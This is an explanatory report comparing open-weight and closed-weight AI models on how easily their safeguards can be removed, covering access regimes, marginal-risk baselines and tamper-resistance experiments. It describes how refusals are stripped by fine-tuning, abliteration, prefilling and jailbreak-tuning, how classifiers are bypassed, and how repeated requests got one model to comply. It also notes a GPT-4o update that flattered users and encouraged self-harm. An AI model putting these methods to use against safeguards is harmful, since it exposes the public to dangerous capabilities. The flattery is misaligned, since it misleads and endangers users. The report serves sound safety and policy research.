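# Open and Closed Model Weights: Does the Distinction Still Predict How Easily Safeguards Can Be Removed?

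## What withholding model weights is meant to prevent

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The weights of a closed-weight model stay on the servers of the developer or its cloud partners, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published some of the strongest open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most capable models closed.

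Closed weights protect a large commercial investment, but developers also defend them on safety grounds. They train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and argue that outsiders cannot remove these safeguards without the weights. An outsider might still get around this by paying the provider to retrain the model on the outsider's own examples, training a copy on the model's answers, or stealing the weights.

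### What a download gives its holder

A model that cost a great deal to train can fit in a fairly small file. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has 116.8 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The finished file is 60.8 gibibytes, and the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes. Anyone who downloads the file gets the result of that training without paying for it.

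Someone who has a model's weights can run the model unobserved, study its inner workings, alter it and pass on copies. They usually don't get the training data or training code, which is why Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) explain in *Open-Access AI* that an outside engineer with only the weights of Meta's Llama models can adjust Llama but cannot rebuild it on a different design or use it to make a true successor. This seriously limits a would-be competitor but hardly limits someone who wants the existing model without its refusals, because removing them takes only the weights.

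The usual way to remove safeguards is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The software runs each example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired output more likely. Nobel and colleagues give the harmless example of an engineer who retrains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in Sondheim's style. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse requests, and someone who has the weights can use it to undo that training. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of doing so at less than $200.

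Some providers sell hosted fine-tuning of their closed models. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its own servers, and the customer uses the altered version through the API. The provider keeps the weights and can forbid some kinds of training material. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

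Distillation does not require access to the original model's weights. The copier sends a strong model many prompts, collects its answers, and trains a second model to answer in the same way. The second model gains some of the original's abilities, and the copier holds its weights.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from helping with harmful requests. Training builds refusals into the model's weights. External safeguards work only while the provider runs the model. They include filters on requests and answers, software that monitors accounts for suspicious patterns, and identity checks on customers.

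In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products built on the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests that concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts at distillation, and pass them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. For Mythos 5, the company switched off the cybersecurity classifiers. The underlying model can therefore write an attack in both products, and classifiers that run outside the model keep the public from using that ability. Someone who copied the weights of Fable 5 would in effect have Mythos 5, and would have only the model's trained refusals left to overcome.

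A developer can publish filters along with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) considers this worth doing but notes that a user who runs the model can trivially turn the filters off. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. Sometimes users can get past refusals without reversing the training. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks but complied after testers repeated the requests a few times.

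Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in closed weights. The comparison is also between a lightly guarded model and a heavily guarded one, so it does not isolate the effect of publishing the weights. An open-weight developer could have trained stronger refusals, though it could not have forced people running the model to keep the filters.

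### Four claims for keeping weights closed

The safety argument for withholding model weights combines four claims: that outsiders cannot alter the model, and that the provider can see misuse, withdraw access, and fix flaws after release. These claims are worth testing separately because one can be false while the others are true.

OpenAI explained the reasoning behind the first claim in the model card for its own open release. Once the weights were out, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals or train them directly for harm, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past safeguards, work on open and closed models alike, so the claim is only that withholding weights prevents tampering with the model itself. This holds outright only where the provider offers no fine-tuning service, which leaves attackers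 with only prompts. Casper and colleagues note in a footnote that several of the studies they cite as evidence of tampering used providers' own fine-tuning services. Where such a service exists, preventing tampering depends on how well the provider screens what customers upload.

Withholding weights is meant to help the provider see misuse, because every request to a closed model passes through machines that the provider or its partners control. The provider can check who its customers are, keep records and ban accounts. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic required all traffic, including that of business customers, to be retained for 30 days so that it could study attacks spread over many requests. The company admits that this hurts it somewhat with those customers. Misuse can still be hard to recognise in the records, because much advanced work in security and biology is dual-use, and Anthropic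 notes that the same question can come from a professional or an attacker.

A provider that withholds a model's weights can quickly shut off access to it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, apparently because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak was serious, but the company complied and, because the order was so broad, disabled both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that access was off by the next day and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension. Anthropic later restored access. A shutdown does not delete answers that customers have already saved, including any collected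 for distillation.

A downloaded model has no comparable switch. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual misusers. But determined misusers can find the file elsewhere or may already have it. When Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

Their example of repair after release also comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make people use it. Repair is important to the case for closed weights because developers do not expect their safeguards to hold forever. Anthropic wrote that someone would probably eventually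 find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It planned to make such a jailbreak hard to find, to notice quickly if someone found one, and to shut it down. This plan relies on monitoring and repair at least as much as on keeping the weights secret.

### What openness offers in return

Publishing weights has benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. Researchers can look inside the model, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent groups do safety research on a system close to the leading ones. Hospitals and law firms can run a model on their own machines without sending data to anyone. Small companies and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model they could never have afforded to train. This puts some competitive pressure on the large providers, though Nobel and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 shut out companies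 with more than 700 million monthly users. AISI adds that an open-weight model is a dependable base because no provider can change or discontinue it, which also means that no provider can withdraw it from people who misuse it.

### Access regimes

"Open" and "closed" are two points on a longer range. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo, to models whose weights, code and data are published without restrictions. The last three levels all let outsiders download the model and differ only in what else comes with it, which makes little difference to someone removing safeguards. Two other levels let outsiders only send prompts, through an app or an API. Merging the three download levels, merging the two prompt-only levels, and adding a level for vetted customers gives five access regimes, or sets of terms on which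 outsiders can use a model. The table shows which of the four claims each regime satisfies by design, regardless of how well the provider implements it.

| Access regime | Example | Outsiders cannot alter the model | Provider can see misuse | Provider can withdraw access | Provider can fix flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flamingo | Yes | Yes (no outside use) | Yes (none given) | Yes |
| Vetted access | Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
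| Prompting only | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | OpenAI's fine-tuning service | Only as far as the provider's checks allow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Download | gpt-oss-120b | No | No | No | No |

Most of the table consists of yes entries above a row of no entries, which is the best argument for treating the download as the dividing line. Hosted fine-tuning is the exception, and people usually call such models closed. The table also doesn't show that with vetted access, the provider has already removed some of the safeguards for the customer, even though the customer cannot alter the model.

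Access to a model can also widen over time. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before it published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and two months later sold a model of the same class to everyone, protected by classifiers. A provider can reverse any of these steps except publishing the weights.

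The table describes what a provider can do with the model it runs. Distillation doesn't change that model, so all four claims remain true of the original, but none of them covers the copy. Theft has a similar effect, except that the thief gets the original's full abilities. Someone else could therefore have a version without safeguards even if the table shows a yes in every column.

### The question in terms of cost

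Neither side of the argument relies on an unbreakable safeguard. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the work burdensome. Anthropic says much the same about jailbreaks. Models therefore differ in how much effort it takes to get past their protections, and the useful measure is tamperability, which is how easily an outsider can obtain a version of a model without its safeguards and with its abilities intact. Tamper resistance is a narrower idea, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. A closed model might have very little tamper resistance and still be hard to tamper with, because the attacker must first reach the weights or find a substitute for them.

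Intact abilities matter because a weaker model without safeguards is often easy to get. In its July 2026 study, AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On that evidence, withholding the most capable models delays attackers' access to similar abilities. Fasano and colleagues defend the limited release of Mythos Preview on the grounds that it let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable tool, and GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after the announcement. A release's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing tools already allow, is a separate matter from how easily someone can remove the model's safeguards.

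If withholding weights still protects safeguards as well as developers say it does, an unguarded copy of a closed model should be much harder to get than one of an equally capable open model, whichever route the attacker takes. If it doesn't, the difficulty will depend mostly on other factors, such as whether the provider sells fine-tuning, how closely it watches for distillation, and how well it secures its servers.

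## Conceptual analyses: marginal risk and the choice of baseline

To estimate the marginal risk of a release, an analyst has to choose a baseline to compare it with. Much of the disagreement about open weights comes from different choices of baseline. Releasing a model's weights appears to add more risk if the baseline is a closed model that no outsider can alter than if it is one that customers can fine-tune, rivals can copy or spies can steal.

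### Six steps for judging a release

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They applied it to two kinds of misuse: automated searches for security flaws in software, and altered sexual images of real people, made without their consent. Several of the researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

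The analyst first identifies the threat by specifying who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would attack. Attackers looking for software flaws range from lone hackers to states. Those who make abusive images of real people are typically individuals or online groups, and they target both people they know and public figures.

The second and third steps describe the risks and defences that would exist without open models. Hackers had long used fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks. People could already make sexualised images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot built on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Software companies defend against hackers by layering their protections and paying outsiders to report flaws. Little stops people from making sexualised images, because the software runs on ordinary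 devices, but platforms can take the images down.

The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models make things worse. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws, but they had plenty of evidence for the images. People were fine-tuning open image models to depict particular individuals, and non-experts could use these models much more easily than Photoshop.

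In the fifth step, the analyst considers how hard it is to defend against the added risk. Software companies can run the new flaw-finding tools on their own code. Nobody can withdraw an image model that runs on a phone, so the paper recommends cracking down on models tailored for this abuse and on the distribution of the pictures. In the last step, the analyst writes down the assumptions and uncertainties.

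They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second. They also graded seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but that it does not show on its own that open models add risk.

The conclusion about software flaws is now old, and it rests on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. AISI found in 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months, which is a good reason to redo the analysis before anyone relies on it. The procedure also has limits, which its designers acknowledge. Because it does not weigh added risk against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has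 thought of, a developer could complete all six steps and still not know whether to publish.

### A gradient of release and a case for caution

A year earlier, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) had described openness as a matter of degree, with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through an API, download, and fully open, which includes the training data and code. More open releases make outside research and auditing easier and control harder. Solaiman gives no method for estimating how much risk each step adds, so the scheme is better for describing the options than for choosing between them.

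Solaiman treats fine-tuning as an extra function that a provider can add to an API, but also describes API access as unlikely to produce a modified version of the model. These points are hard to reconcile, because a customer who fine-tunes a model gets a modified version, even if it stays on the provider's servers. The later seven-level scale in Bengio and colleagues' report gives fine-tuning its own level. Solaiman also records how a planned restriction can fail. Stability AI at first offered its image model Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

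Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, focused mainly on future models and argued that some would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They doubted that openness would make highly capable AI safer in the way it often does for open-source software, where defenders can inspect the code and fix its flaws. Attackers can disable a published model's safeguards and train it to do new harmful things, while researchers need a lot of time and money to find its flaws and often have no simple fix. They also argued that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in safer ways, such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors.

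Kapoor and colleagues included Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks among the seven studies they graded, and found that it lacked evidence of marginal risk. That is fair, but nobody in 2023 could have had such evidence about models that did not exist. Their more useful disagreement is about the baseline. Seger and colleagues compare publication with access through an API, where the provider can restrict users and run filters, and their argument is strongest if those controls work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer in itself. They want analysts to examine how well the API's safeguards hold up, and point out that customers can also fine-tune away the safeguards of some closed models. If this fine-tuning is cheap and leaves the model's abilities intact, much of the gap between open and closed models disappears.

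### Choosing the baseline

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief that names closed models and older technologies as possible baselines for an open model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists other baselines: human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year and a company's own previous model.

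The choice of baseline can reverse the result, because a model might help a beginner far more than a search engine does but no more than a model released a month earlier. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that studies of biological or cyber misuse usually compare a model's help with what people can find through an internet search. They add that comparing a particular model with other available models could be useful for judging its release.

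*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates pre-AI baselines, which leave out modern AI systems (for example, by assuming the technology of 2023), from post-AI baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of companies' safety policies found that developers do not consistently specify which kind they mean, so two companies that both report low marginal risk can be making quite different claims.

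Anyone using a post-AI baseline has to decide how much of closed models' capability to count. Counting the best closed model at full capability is right only if attackers can use all its abilities for harm, and leaving it out is right only if its safeguards never fail. The right amount is somewhere in between and depends on the attacker's resources.

### An illustrative formula

The formula below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an attacker has a budget of *b*. Each route to a model without safeguards has a cost, *c*, and gives the attacker a system with some level of ability, *a*, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before a new release, the attacker can reach this much ability:

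*A*(*b*) = the highest *a* among all routes with *c* ≤ *b*

The new release has ability *a*\* and costs *c*\* to strip of its safeguards and run. It adds only what exceeds the attacker's existing best:

*M*(*b*) = *a*\* − *A*(*b*), if *c*\* ≤ *b* and *a*\* > *A*(*b*); otherwise 0

| Route to a model without safeguards | Cost | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Older open-weight model | $200 | 50 |
| Hosted fine-tuning of a closed model | $5,000 | 70 |
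| Distillation of a closed model | $500,000 | 75 |
| Theft of a closed model's weights | $50 million | 90 |
| New open-weight release | $1,000 | 70 |

A poor attacker with $2,000 could previously afford only the older open-weight model, which gave them an ability of 50. The new release raises that to 70, a gain of 20. A rich attacker with $1 million could already reach 75 by distillation, so they gain nothing from the release.

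The rich attacker's result depends on how well the provider protects the closed model. If the provider blocked distillation but kept selling fine-tuning, the rich attacker would drop to 70 and still gain nothing from the release. If the provider blocked both, the rich attacker would have only the older open model and would gain 20 from the release, just like the poor one. Better protection of closed models therefore increases the marginal risk of other developers' open releases.

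A different release can help only the rich attacker. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. If the new model had an ability of 85, and removing its safeguards and running it cost $100,000, the rich attacker would gain 10 while the poor one would gain nothing.

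This could change quickly because, as Tse and colleagues also observe, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else. If the poor attacker could run that version on rented hardware for $500, the gain would rise from zero to 35.

The formula leaves out the skill and time that theft takes in addition to money, and the records that an attacker leaves with the provider when using a fine-tuning service. A single number for ability cannot describe a model that is good at hacking and poor at biology. Harm also does not rise steadily with ability. If an attack requires an ability of 60, going from 50 to 70 makes it possible, but going from 70 to 90 may make little difference.

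Still, the formula shows what researchers need to measure: the cost of each route, how much of the model's ability survives it, and how much attackers can spend. Conceptual analysis cannot supply these values, and modest changes in them can reverse the answer. If hosted fine-tuning in the example cost $1,500 instead of $5,000, the new release would add nothing for the poor attacker either.

Some researchers have started to estimate such quantities for AI in general. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar method to cybercrime scenarios, from phishing to ransomware against small businesses, and treats different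 kinds of attacker separately. Separating the attackers is sensible, since the example shows how much their budgets matter. But both papers compare a world with AI to one without it, so neither estimates the risk added by publishing weights instead of withholding them.

### Small increases that add up

Bengio and colleagues raise the objection that, when releases are judged by marginal risk, each may add an acceptable amount while the total grows large. Suppose ten open-weight models are released in sequence, and each gives the poor attacker three more points of ability than the last. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor sees ten small increases, even though the attacker has gained 30 points in total.

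*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern, describing a "boiling frog" dynamic in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it. Raman and colleagues also say that making open-weight releases depend on comparisons with a developer's previous open release is a slippery slope. Company policies can make the problem worse. GovAI found that some companies' safety frameworks let them relax their own protections once a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker protections.

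Marginal risk also has defenders. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, limits should usually apply to the increase in risk it causes. The paper adds that companies should state this increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. GovAI considers the approach generally sensible, and its report notes that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk. A practical argument for the approach is that withholding a model does little to protect people from abilities that attackers can already download.

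These replies give good reasons to measure marginal risk, but small increases can still accumulate. When releases come one after another, regulators can track the total by adding up the increases or by comparing every model with a baseline from the same fixed date. A fixed baseline attributes to each new model everything that earlier ones had already made possible, so regulators also need the moving baseline to judge whether stopping one more release would help. Tse and colleagues accept the objection and recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release.

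Adding up the steps works less well when several developers decide at the same time. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the concept as an excuse for unacceptable risks. The discussion below it includes a hypothetical case of three developers with independent 80% risks. If these are risks of causing a disaster, any two developers together make one 96% likely, and all three make it 99.2% likely. Each can therefore truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. Two companies about to publish similar open-weight models could excuse themselves in the same way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly warns that if companies count the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

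### When a release needs extra testing

Bengio and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should use the established tests for closed models and add tests that account for tampering. Two proposals differ on how to decide which releases need the most scrutiny.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tying a model's openness to demonstrated safety, with a risk assessment required before any release. Most models could remain open. A model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could experiment with it in a closed environment without handling the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release. They leave the thresholds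 to government AI safety institutes, which would develop them with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

The framework by Tse and colleagues, produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, decides how much testing an open-weight model needs by comparing it with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release. One that matches them would go through standardised tests, and one well below them would need only simplified evaluation. Z.ai publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in where these thresholds are set.

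The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same model. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks and Anthropic's risk tests measure different things. Under the Concordia AI and Z.ai scheme, R1 would need standardised tests because it was close to the closed models. Under the Brussels proposal, the decision would depend on whether R1 itself was too dangerous, regardless of what its competitors could do.

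Distance from the closed frontier is a poor measure of marginal risk, because attackers can misuse a closed model's abilities only if they get past its safeguards. If those safeguards hold, a release that merely matches the frontier could add a great deal of risk. The measure also shifts as closed models improve, so a model that needs standardised tests today might qualify for lighter ones next year, although it would be no less dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly compensate for this with fixed red lines, such as those for biological and cyber threats, which would halt a release regardless of how the model compared with other models.

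Their framework specifies what to test in more detail than *Beyond the Binary* does. Before publishing a model, the developer would try to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning and editing the weights, then measure the altered model's most dangerous capabilities. The developer would repeat the tests after any important change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release.

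Tse and colleagues would also count an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because they think a provider's control over access reduces the risk. Yet they acknowledge that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards through fine-tuning services. Where customers can do this, the provider's control reduces the risk by less, so the same reasoning supports stricter thresholds and worst-case tests for the closed model too.

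## Experiments on downloaded models: how cheaply safeguards are removed

The strength of a downloaded model's safeguards depends on how much work it takes to remove them and how much their removal damages the model's abilities. In most experiments, removal takes little work and does little damage, even when the developer has trained the model to resist tampering. The main exception is a method that keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place.

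### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, by predicting text from an enormous collection of documents. Developers add refusals later, in a much shorter round of training on how to respond to requests. This later training changes what the model does when someone asks for help with a weapon, but leaves its knowledge of chemistry in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that a little more training can revive.

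An attacker doesn't need to teach the model anything dangerous. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) observe in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that people who fine-tune a model for harm are often only removing its refusals.

Fine-tuning removes safeguards by training the model on examples of complying with requests it would otherwise refuse. Abliteration edits the weights without further training. It relies on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on a single pattern in a model's internal activity, which is strong when the model processes a request it will refuse and weak otherwise. Software can estimate this pattern by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, then change the weights to suppress it.

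Abliteration can only remove refusals. It adds no knowledge to the model and may slightly damage what is already there. Fine-tuning needs more computing power and a suitable set of examples, but it can also add new skills, so it is the more worrying method when the attacker is well funded.

Abliteration used to require an expert. According to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story published by WYSU, free software now automates it, needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop could do it. That can be true only of small models, because a model the size of gpt-oss-120b will not run on such a laptop.

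### TamperBench: safety and ability measured together

Researchers who invent defences against tampering usually test them in their own way, which makes the results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same attacks and scoring to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, which had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or other attacks.

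The benchmark includes nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, to represent a customer who weakens the safeguards by accident. Three fine-tune it on harmful data in different ways, one of them in several languages. Another three, known as jailbreak-tuning, train the model to comply when a request comes in a particular form. The last disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging, since a real attacker could also try more than once.

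They scored answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that rates each answer from 0 to 1 according to how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A score of 0.85 doesn't mean the model answered 85% of requests, so these figures are not attack success rates. To measure ability, they used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its original accuracy, so a model that began at 45% had to stay above about 40%.

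Without this limit, the results would be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness alone, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to any request, but its answers are of little use to anyone, including criminals.

With the limit in place, at least one attack still pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74 for each of the 21 models. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data was close behind at 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker would lose little by using the simplest method.

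Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after this fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after the malicious attacks. This supports the view that the knowledge was already in the model, because harmless examples could not have supplied it.

None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. The best known is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and rewards the model for refusing afterwards. The version of Llama that TAR's inventors published had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, against about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

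Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. Two of the defences ruined the Llama models' general ability and still left them highly harmful after an attack. Four made almost no difference on Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two.

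The defences did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and with only 2% of the training data harmful. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. But someone who has the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps, and under the full attack the score was at least 0.82 whatever the defence's settings. A company that runs the training on its own servers can set such a limit, so these defences may be more useful for hosted fine-tuning than for the open-weight models they are supposed to protect.

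Defences also tend to perform worse in independent tests than in the papers that propose them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that these papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Independent testers found that the best defences lasted several hundred steps.

### Simpler attacks on models built to resist fine-tuning

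Most of these defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues tested two defences, TAR and SEAM, against an attacker who does not. SEAM ties harmful and ordinary skills together during training, so that fine-tuning the model for harm should wreck its general ability.

They tried abliteration and prefilling, neither of which involves training. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. A separate model then judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after abliteration for three standard sets of harmful requests.

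| Set of requests | Ordinary safety training | SEAM added | TAR added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the model safer for ordinary users but did almost nothing to stop abliteration. This is unsurprising, since SEAM counters a kind of training that abliteration does not use. Prefilling was much less effective than abliteration and never took the SEAM version of this model above 10%, although it worked better on smaller models.

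These rates need some discounting because Kuo and colleagues produced 96 abliterated versions of each model and counted a request as successful if any of them answered it. Against SEAM, a single version picked at random succeeded on only 4% to 5% of requests. But an attacker could first check which versions worked on a few sample requests. Ten versions chosen that way succeeded on 70% to 96% of requests, close to the result with all 96. The attack still takes few resources, but it requires some trial and error.

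TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much. Abliteration's success rate against it on HarmBench is 33% in the main comparison but 77% in a later table captioned as reporting the same search. If the higher figure is right, most of TAR's apparent strength on HarmBench disappears. Kuo and colleagues also found that the defences generally made the models worse at following ordinary instructions.

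They propose including abliteration among the attacks that a model is trained against. This lowered the success of abliteration and prefilling by 10% to 20%. But each defence only makes a known attack harder, and someone with the weights can choose another.

### Removing the knowledge instead of the willingness

*Deep Ignorance* is the strongest evidence that an open-weight model can resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reasoned that an attacker can't restore knowledge a model never had. They filtered material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the rest.

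The filter first searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". Over 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the strictest version, the filter discarded the rest, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a more selective version, a small AI classifier reviewed flagged documents during the last stage of training and returned the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

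The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). O'Brien and colleagues tested them with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model could score 46% on the standard test by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone.

They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier methods, applied after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps and often within a few dozen. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text did not restore the knowledge. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, another method, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful topics.

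The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, a much better trade-off than TAR offered. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss, and Casper and colleagues note that the filter discarded many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

The filter fails when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

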